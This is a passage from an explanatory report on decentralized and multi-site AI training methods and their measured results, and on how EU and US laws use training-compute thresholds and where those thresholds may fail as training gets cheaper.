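They treat Δ as one large gradient and use it to update the shared model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. This works much better than averaging the copies. Every machine then starts the next round from the updated model.

The machines communicate H times less often. According to Epoch AI, Douillard's team used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI cites later measurements in which going from one machine to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase costs the same, n machines need about

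$$n^{\ln 1.5/\ln 8} \approx n^{0.195}$$

times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result. For 10,000 machines that is a factor of six, though nobody has tested DiLoCo with nearly that many.

A refinement called Streaming DiLoCo synchronizes a different slice of the parameters at each step while training continues. When it sends updates as 4-bit numbers, it uses about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

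In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) went further and stopped making fast machines wait for slow ones. They trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of Google's chips, and the benchmark scores were about the same as with ordinary training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. Even with scores this close, the method could still be modestly less efficient.

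Another test used groups of chips that ran at different speeds. When a central program waited for all eight groups at each synchronization, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When it went ahead with whichever update arrived first, the chips never stopped, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for a few more updates brought the score back to 37.0 with no idle time.

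### Sending fewer bits and only the largest changes

Machines can also shrink each update by rounding its numbers, though this makes the update less accurate. Rounding from 32 bits to 8 makes the update four times smaller, and rounding to 4 bits makes it eight times smaller. Some researchers have tried a single bit per number, but Epoch AI says nobody has shown that this works at scale.

A larger saving comes from sending only the biggest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a method called SparseLoCo, which combines this with rounding and local steps. Each machine divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. A number takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so the saving is

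$$\frac{4096 \times 32}{64 \times (2+12)} \approx 146$$

The machine keeps whatever it didn't send, multiplies it by 0.95, and adds it to the next update. A small change that recurs therefore builds up until it is large enough to send. Without this step, called error feedback, the model would never learn from such changes.

With 30 local steps per round, the total saving is about 4,400-fold, which is less than the DeepSeek-V3 example needs. Using 500 local steps would raise it to 73,000-fold but make the model somewhat worse. Lidin and colleagues report that SparseLoCo produces better models than DiLoCo does, even with the compression, but most of them work at Covenant AI, which uses SparseLoCo. Epoch AI expects such methods to reduce model quality moderately.

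### Splitting the layers among machines

All of these methods require each participant to hold the whole model, which rules out gaming cards for large models. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few layers. It passes its results to the machine with the next layers, and the corrections later travel back the same way.

Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, works through the communication for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token, so a passage of 4,096 tokens gives

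$$4096 \times 4096 \times 32 \approx 5.4\times10^{8}\ \text{bits}$$

At 100 megabits per second, sending this takes about 5 seconds, or nearly three minutes if each of the 32 layers is on a different machine. Training needs hundreds of thousands of such passes. Communication shrinks relative to computation as models grow, because doubling a network's width doubles the results to send but quadruples the arithmetic.

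Snewin's company, Pluralis, restricts each layer's results to a limited set of patterns, so it can describe them with about a hundredth as many numbers. Sending these numbers takes about 0.05 seconds, and the next machine can reconstruct the results exactly. The restriction could make the network less capable, although Pluralis reports that an 8-billion-parameter model with this design performs about as well as a normal one.

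Machines that hold the same layers still have to average their corrections. Pluralis used an approximation that shrinks the corrections 64-fold, from 800 megabytes to 12.5 for each layer. During its public run, home computers dropped out so often that some machines averaged with only 10% of the others. Copies of the same layer then drifted apart, so Pluralis had to average some of their parameters directly every five steps.

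### Reinforcement learning with slightly outdated copies

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, and each machine can do that alone. The machines can use a copy of the model that is two to five steps old while the central trainers prepare a new one. Each machine uploads only text, but it has to download new versions of the model. A model with 32 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second.

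The machines that generate attempts never exchange gradients, though there is no single figure for how much this saves. The drawback is that some attempts come from a slightly worse version of the model, so they are less useful for improving the current one.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 in this way with more than 800 machines, starting from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The company reported that INTELLECT-2 scored only slightly better in mathematics and programming than QwQ-32B, already a strong reasoning model. The run therefore showed that the method works, but not that volunteers could create such a model from scratch. Prime Intellect trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a conventional cluster.

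### What the main runs produced

The table compares the main decentralized runs with three models trained on conventional clusters. The MMLU scores are from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models the same way. Guessing gives a score of 25%. The compute figures come from the 6ND rule, except for INTELLECT-1's.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
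| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | MMLU 32.7% |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | started from QwQ-32B | no estimate | over 800 machines | slightly better than QwQ-32B |
| Pluralis, public run | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6e21 | 303 people | matched Pluralis's centralized baseline |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | approved participants | MMLU 24.2% |
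| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | at least 70, up to 20 at a time | MMLU 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4e22 | one company | MMLU 41.7% |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5e23 | one cluster | MMLU 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4e23 | one company | MMLU 65.6% |

Pluralis also trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model, which Epoch AI places somewhere between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP.

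INTELLECT-1 did clearly worse than LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with only 40% more compute. Consilience, from Nous Research, scored no better than guessing on MMLU, although the tested version came from the first part of a training run that was still going.

Covenant-72B is the first decentralized model to compete with conventional ones of its size. It beat K2 on three of seven benchmarks and LLaMA-2-70B on two. The models also had different training text, so these results don't isolate the effect of the training method. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) lists an MMLU score of 61.1% for the 72-billion-parameter model at around a trillion tokens. The finished model scored 67.1%, probably in large part because it had also gone through a final training phase on better text.

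Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, so matching it is no longer a high standard. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 40.9% on MMLU-Pro. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter chat model, which fits on a gaming card, got about 70% in a separate collection of scores.

Covenant-72B also required more hardware than ordinary volunteers have. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-center chips that cost several hundred thousand dollars for a set of eight. Anyone with that equipment could join without approval. A program checked samples of the participants' updates by measuring whether they reduced the model's error. It penalized participants whose updates helped more on random text than on their assigned text, because those participants had probably copied someone else's work.

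Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1. But the 70 seconds doesn't fit the connection speeds in the same paper, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at that speed. Downloading updates from the 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. The 70 seconds would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster and more than a typical home connection could handle.

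Pluralis did use consumer hardware. More than 1,700 GPUs took part over three weeks, many on connections slower than 100 megabits per second. By the 6ND rule, the network averaged about 9e14 FLOP/s, slightly less than two H100s deliver at the speed of Karpathy's nanochat run. Eight rented H100s could have done the same arithmetic in under five days for about $2,700. The public run successfully tested the software, but it was a very expensive way to get that much computing.

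### Claims and runs from later in 2026

0G Labs (2026), a cryptocurrency company, claimed in a March press release that in July 2025 it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters, which would make it larger than Covenant-72B. The number of parameters alone doesn't show how much training took place. 0G Labs also announced that it had begun to retrain the model publicly and would release the parameters and benchmark scores. Until outsiders can test the result, it isn't comparable with the runs in the table.

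Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes how Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of GPUs, ranging from gaming cards to high-end machines. The article argues for decentralized training and doesn't report how good the model was.

A far larger open project is training a model conventionally, on donated computing. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife had donated the computing for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Training on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5e24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B used. Open Athena expects to finish in December 2026, by which time this one gift will have provided more computing than any known group of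 people has by pooling their machines.

### Is decentralized training catching up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Their size had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 4} \approx 5\ \text{years}$$

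Epoch AI itself gives five and a half years, but it doesn't expect decentralized developers to catch up this decade.

The newer runs suggest that compute is no longer growing 20-fold a year. INTELLECT-1 was finished in late 2024, and Covenant-72B, which needed about eight times as much compute, was finished by March 2026. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. If the 20-fold growth had continued, somebody should have completed a run of nearly 1e25 FLOP by late 2026, but there is no public sign of one. If the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the gap with the frontier has widened to about 2,000-fold.

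Researchers disagree about whether slow connections will stop further growth. Ege Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model on ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI's later article is more optimistic. It estimates that better compression would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times larger, which calls for 64 times the compute. Communicating while computing could allow another fourfold increase in compute. Multiplied together, these improvements give

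$$6\times10^{22} \times 64 \times 4 \approx 1.5\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is close to GPT-4's total but only 3% of Grok 4's. Going further would require methods that developers haven't yet combined or tested at that scale.

### How much computing could people pool?

Epoch AI thinks the harder problem is getting enough machines. It used two existing networks to estimate how many people might contribute.

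Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, peaked at 2.43e18 FLOP/s in 2020. A network that fast could do about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. But each computer in Folding@home can run its simulations alone, while computers training a model together must constantly exchange data. At 30% of peak speed, and with the sixfold penalty for 10,000 machines, the useful total falls to about 1e24 FLOP, twice what Covenant-72B used. Today's consumer graphics cards are several times faster than those of 2020, which would make up for part of the loss.

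The comparison also depends on people's reasons for joining. Folding@home peaked early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people wanted to help find treatments. Fewer people would probably donate electricity to train a chatbot that is worse than those they can already use for free.

Bitcoin shows that the prospect of payment can attract a large amount of equipment without a central owner. Its miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that the same money would buy a gigawatt AI data center capable of a training run of about 3e27 FLOP. Miners couldn't simply switch to training, because most of their chips can only mine. For a training network to attract as much equipment by paying in its own currency, buyers would have to value that currency as much as they value bitcoin.

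From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It says growth could continue at the current rate for three to six years. At 20-fold a year, though, 50-fold and 5,000-fold increases would take only 1.3 and 2.8 years. Three to six years would fit growth of about fourfold a year.

Another of its figures looks too high. Epoch AI put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9e17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than the fastest AI data centers. According to Lidin and colleagues, an average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and each did 30 steps of 192 passages with 2,048 tokens. That is about 199 million tokens every 21 minutes, which gives

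$$\frac{6 \times 72\times10^{9} \times 1.99\times10^{8}}{1270\ \text{s}} \approx 6.8\times10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

By this count, the network was over 4,000 times slower than a frontier data center. Epoch AI's own 30-fold figure also fits the lower speed of 6.8e16 FLOP/s, because Folding@home's peak was 36 times that speed but less than three times the higher speed of 9e17 FLOP/s.

The world has enough AI chips. Epoch AI estimated the total as equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. If 1% of them worked together for 100 days at nanochat's speed per chip, they would do about 6.8e26 FLOP, more than it took to train Grok 4. But chip owners can usually rent out spare time, so they have little reason to give it away.

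### Who would pay, and why?

At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, renting the computing power to train Covenant-72B would cost about $800,000. A decentralized network has to cover a similar cost unless its participants accept a loss.

Fair Observer argues that pooled machines have a large cost advantage because people have already bought them and because maintenance and cooling make up about half the cost of a data center. But their owners still have to pay for electricity. An RTX 4090 drawing 450 watts for 100 days uses about $160 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running at 30% of its peak speed, it does computing in that time that would cost about $360 to rent. If it spends half its time waiting for other machines, or if the pooled run needs twice as much compute for the same quality, most of the advantage is gone.

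Covenant-72B's participants earned the cryptocurrency of Bittensor, a network that rewards people for AI work. BTC-ECHO's German article *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that Bittensor halved its daily payout from 7,200 coins to 3,600 in December 2025. Its 128 sub-networks compete for those coins, and only those that attract more investment than they lose receive any. The money for training therefore depends partly on what investors expect the coins to be worth. Covenant AI gave the finished model away, so its use doesn't directly fund the next run.

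A network could sell access to its model instead. Splitting the layers among machines might help prevent copying, because no participant would need to hold the whole model. But customers would compare the service with cheaper and better models from large companies.

Some people may contribute for political reasons. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, has called decentralized training a "political technology" because it lets people outside the big companies take part in AI development. Governments, universities or companies might pay for a model they could control, but they could usually use that money to rent a cluster, or ask for a donated one, as Open Athena did. Pooling makes the most sense for groups that already own suitable machines in several places and can't easily move them.

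### One company linking its own data centers

Large companies also train models across several sites, but they have fast private connections and control all the machines. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could link 23 sites across the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. The sites would use 10 gigawatts of power, enough for a training run of 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days.

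The example model has 72 trillion parameters. The company would process a batch every 4.8 seconds and wants each synchronization to take less than a quarter of a second. At 16 bits per parameter and 6e15 bits per second, the transfer takes

$$\frac{72\times10^{12} \times 16}{6\times10^{15}} \approx 0.19\ \text{s}$$

The signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel through the cable. Even if the chips did nothing during synchronization, the run would take only about 5% longer. The link is 100 million times faster than the home connection in the DeepSeek-V3 example, so the run doesn't need compression or extra local steps. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

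Companies already spread training across data centers on a smaller scale. Glenn Lockwood's notes on *multicluster training* list Google's first Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. They also describe a Microsoft network that carries up to 400 terabits per second between data centers. SemiAnalysis expected Google to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026 from three campuses about 15 miles apart around Omaha and a fourth some 50 miles away in Lincoln.

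Google has also tested its low-communication methods over slower links, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions at 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Google DeepMind, 2026). That is still at least 33 times the speed of the home connection. The methods are attractive partly because they handle chip failures better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the broken chips, while training split across eight loosely connected groups of chips did useful work 88% of the time. The method also lets a company add older chips, or chips that are available only at night.

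Power is the main reason to spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI found that US grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts, and that many existing gas plants have a few hundred megawatts to spare. It still expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get enough power there. Long-distance links require permits in several states and add more things that can break, and a future training method might need faster communication than the cables allow.

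## Which laws use compute thresholds, and why was compute chosen?

Several governments use training compute to decide which AI developers must follow extra safety rules. The European Union's main threshold is 1e25 FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4, and California and New York use 1e26. Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized training run with a known result, used about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

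### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", which could cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making.

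The *General FAQ* from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists what a developer above the threshold has to do. The developer must test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and hacking, and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers are supposed to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so the notice can be due before the model is trained.

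A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't help the developer's case, because the Commission considers a model risky even if its developer has reduced the risk. The standard rises as the best models improve, so a model trained with 2e25 FLOP probably has a better case now than it would have had in 2023. The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 1e25 FLOP in the stricter group if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

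The Act gives no compute figure for general-purpose models, so the guidelines supply one. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. It based the figure on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5e22 and 6.5e23 FLOP. The law firm Freshfields notes that an earlier draft proposed 1e22. The 1e23 figure is only indicative, so a versatile model below it can still be general-purpose, and a model that only transcribes speech isn't, even if its training took 1e24 FLOP.

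Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties. They must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are in the systemic-risk group.

All these duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). An EU law of July 2026 postponed other parts of the AI Act but left these duties on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.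 Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety measures. Being questioned did not mean that a company had broken the law.

The Commission can change the 1e25 threshold without a new act of parliament, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold is still 1e25 in the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July changes.

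### The United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. Companies had to tell the government about any model they were training or planning to train with more than 1e26 operations. They also had to share the results of safety tests and describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 1e23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

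In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same 1e26 figure, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations. Anyone who develops one must publish basic information about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

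New York's RAISE Act also uses 1e26. In the version legislators passed in June 2025, a model had to cost more than $100 million in compute as well. A 1e26 run costs about that much at Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, so the two conditions would have covered nearly the same models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace the cost condition with California's $500 million revenue test. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

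Illinois's SB 315 also has a compute threshold. The decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act uses 1e26 as well.

### Known models against the thresholds

The table uses the compute estimates given earlier. A "yes" in the last column means only that the model meets the compute threshold, because the heavier state duties also depend on the developer's revenue.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Above 1e23 (EU, general-purpose) | Above 1e25 (EU, systemic risk presumed) | Above 1e26 (California, New York) |
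|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6e22 | no | no | no |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8e23 | yes | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | yes | yes | no |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8e25 | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | yes | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | just under 1e27 | yes | yes | yes |

DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's main threshold, so the Commission could apply the stricter rules to it only by designating it. Llama 3.1-405B used nearly four times the threshold, and Meta gets no exemption for letting people download it. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 4 both came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

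The EU's rules also cover volunteers who pool their machines to train a model. If a group trains a general-purpose model this way and releases it in the EU, the Commission will usually hold the coordinator responsible, though it decides case by case.

### What counts as training compute

The EU's guidelines have the most detailed counting rules. For the 1e25-operation threshold, a developer should generally count all computing that contributed to the model's abilities, but not safety tests or experiments that only informed its researchers. Most of a large company's research computing may therefore be excluded, since the final training run is often only a small part of it. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

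**Fine-tuning.** When the original developer trains its model further, the extra compute goes into the same total. SB 53 has a similar rule, which covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If another company does the fine-tuning, the EU normally treats it as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

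For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original training compute is 1.1e24 FLOP, which would cost about $1.9 million at the rate DeepSeek reported. A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of 1e25 FLOP if that model is in the systemic-risk group, and a third of 1e23 otherwise. The overnight LoRA run described earlier used 1.1e18 FLOP, 30,000 times less than the lower of these two thresholds.

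A company that does exceed the limit has to document only its own changes, unless the original model was in the systemic-risk group, in which case the company takes on all the stricter duties. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. As a result, a company could use 1.6e26 FLOP to modify Grok 4, several times the compute used to train GPT-4, without normally counting as a new developer. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a fixed limit of 3e25 FLOP for fine-tuning.

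A developer that trains on synthetic data, meaning text written by a model, must count the computing used to generate that text, unless the text is publicly available. This includes the computing used for discarded text, so a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100.

**Distillation.** The compute that went into the larger model doesn't count. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model shows how much this can leave out. Alibaba had trained the starting model with 1.6e24 FLOP, which counts because the new model contains its parameters. Training on 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's answers adds about 3.4e20. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing those answers took about

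$$2 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 4\times10^{9} \approx 3\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and this counts only if the answers aren't public. The total is still about 1.6e24. The 4e24 FLOP that DeepSeek spent on R1 itself is left out, although the distilled model owes R1 much of its skill at mathematics. New York's legislators took a different view in their June 2025 text, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

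Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should count only pretraining. They say scaling laws describe pretraining compute, and that later training usually adds about 1%, or 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They also think recalculating the total for every fine-tuned version would be impractical. The claim that later training adds little holds up less well now, because developers use much more reinforcement learning, and generating the attempts a model learns from can take a lot of computing, as it did for INTELLECT-2. The EU's broader count is harder to carry out but fits current methods better.

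### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler give six reasons for using compute, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article on the Institute for Law and AI's website, gives much the same list. Both recommend compute only as a first filter. A model that crosses the threshold should get closer scrutiny, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. Other laws use simple numbers in the same way. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

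The most important reason, and the most disputed, is that compute correlates with capability, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its abilities, and abilities predict risk. Scaling laws show that the first link is strong for models trained with similar methods, but the second is looser. For example, OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models could barely do arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2e22 FLOP. Later training and better prompting can also improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, so a model trained with 1e25 FLOP might perform like one trained with 2e26.

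The link from abilities to risk is the weakest, because harm also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. Some specialized models are dangerous even though they use very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that found tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours when researchers set it to look for them. Biden's order tried to cover such cases with a lower threshold for biological data, but it is hard to check how much of a model's training data was biological. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which general-purpose models to examine more closely, but it can miss small specialized models that are dangerous.

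A much stronger reason is that compute can be estimated before training. A developer can apply the 6ND rule once it has chosen the number of parameters and tokens, which it will have planned before reserving tens of thousands of chips. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true value. Since the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, a 30% error amounts to roughly ten weeks of growth. Tests of a model's abilities can't give such early warning because the model has to be trained first, and by then it may already need protection against theft.

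One reason for choosing compute is that outsiders can in principle check the figure afterward. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could confirm roughly how much computing a customer used without seeing its data or its model. In practice this reason is only moderately strong, because the industry has no standard way to measure and report compute, and a company that trains in its own data center has no cloud provider to confirm its figure. Public estimates can be far off when a developer reveals little, but a regulator that can demand records, as the Commission now can, is better placed to check.

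Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer could avoid regulation by making its model do badly on a known test, but training with less compute usually produces a worse model. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, weakens this argument in the EU, where the larger model's compute doesn't count.

The high thresholds spare small developers, which is a strong reason for them. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a run of 1e25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for one of 1e26 about $70 million, assuming low rental prices. Few universities or startups spend that much on one model. This reason is much weaker for the EU's 1e23 figure. Only two models had passed that level in 2017, but over 200 had by the time of the law journal article, and such a run costs about $170,000 at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. The EU compensates by requiring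 less of these developers. California and New York protect small companies more directly with their revenue tests, which will still work if prices fall enough for a startup to afford a 1e26 run.

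## Do compute thresholds keep working as training gets cheaper and more dispersed?

Revenue tests do nothing about a company that builds a dangerous model with too little compute to cross the threshold. Such models should become more common as better methods reduce the compute a given ability requires. At the same time, growing budgets push more models over any fixed threshold.

### Should the number go up or down?

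The EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP dates from 2023, when only the best models had used about that much. If the compute needed for the same abilities has fallen threefold a year since then, a developer could match those models in 2026 with 3.7e23 FLOP. If it has fallen tenfold a year, 1e22 FLOP would be enough. A regulator who wants to cover every model as capable as the best of 2023 would therefore need to lower the threshold every year.

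A regulator who wants to cover the most advanced models should raise the compute threshold, since training Grok 4 took 50 times the EU's figure. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act has this aim, because it compares models with the most advanced ones and names no fixed date. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

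Heim and Koessler also argue that regulators should raise the threshold if models just above it turn out to be fairly harmless, or if falling prices push too many small developers over it. They say regulators should lower it if more people try to misuse AI, or if society is slow to adapt.

The Commission has not changed the threshold. It planned to brief EU governments on an update in September 2025, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged a change but that the Commission had not committed to one.

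### How many models cross the thresholds?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that around 20 models appeared to exceed 1e25 FLOP at the end of 2024. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above that level and 22 more that it couldn't rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028.

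Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is the main forecast for the 1e26 FLOP threshold used in California and New York. Its three scenarios differ mostly in how much companies invest and how many compete near the frontier.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 1e26 by 2027 | Models above 1e26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
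| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These figures include only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited. They also count all versions built on one large training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count once. The true totals could be much higher for thresholds far below the frontier. In May 2025, at least 324 models were above 1e23 FLOP, and Epoch AI considered only 156 of them notable.

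A regulator's workload depends more on the number of developers than on the number of models, because a company can reuse much of one safety plan across several models. The 33 models above 1e25 FLOP came from 12 companies. A regulator can get to know 12 companies well, but would have a harder time with dozens of developers and hundreds of models.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

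None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses when it answers questions. A developer could train a model with less compute than the threshold and then improve its answers by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute this can replace. They start with the inference compute of a model that has the best ratio of parameters to training text. With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula 6ND becomes 120N², and inference takes 2N operations per token, so

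$$2N = 2\sqrt{\frac{C}{120}}$$

A model trained with 1e24 FLOP would use an estimated 1.8e11 operations per token during inference, rounded to 1e11. Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance about 100-fold. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can reduce the training compute needed 1,000- to 10,000-fold. By these figures, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 1e26 if it used 1,000 times as much compute per answer.

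The estimates come from a 2023 analysis, which predates the sale of models trained to reason at length. Many current models already use a lot of inference compute, so they gain less from adding more. Making many attempts helps most when there is a way to pick out the right one, such as a program that runs the code.

Cost also limits the trade. Suppose each answer is 1,000 tokens long. The smaller model saves 9.9e25 FLOP in training but uses about 1.8e17 more for each answer, so the saving is gone after

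$$\frac{9.9\times10^{25}}{1.8\times10^{17}} \approx 550\ \text{million answers}$$

A popular chatbot could give that many answers within days, so its owner would do better to train the larger model. Someone with a few thousand very valuable questions would save a lot with the smaller one. The trade therefore weakens thresholds more for narrow uses than for mass-market products, and a few harmful uses may be narrow.

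Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators convert heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. This would be hard to apply because customers often decide how long a model works on a problem, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn how others run it.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) looks instead at ways to monitor and control models while they are in use. He finds that 15 of 20 such methods already have some commercial technology behind them. But he considers none of them adequate against a state that runs its own models, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it. Controls at a cloud company can survive fine-tuning, but they don't apply to a model running on someone's own gaming card. The ratings are largely one person's judgment, though a second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly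 on five.

### Distillation and post-training

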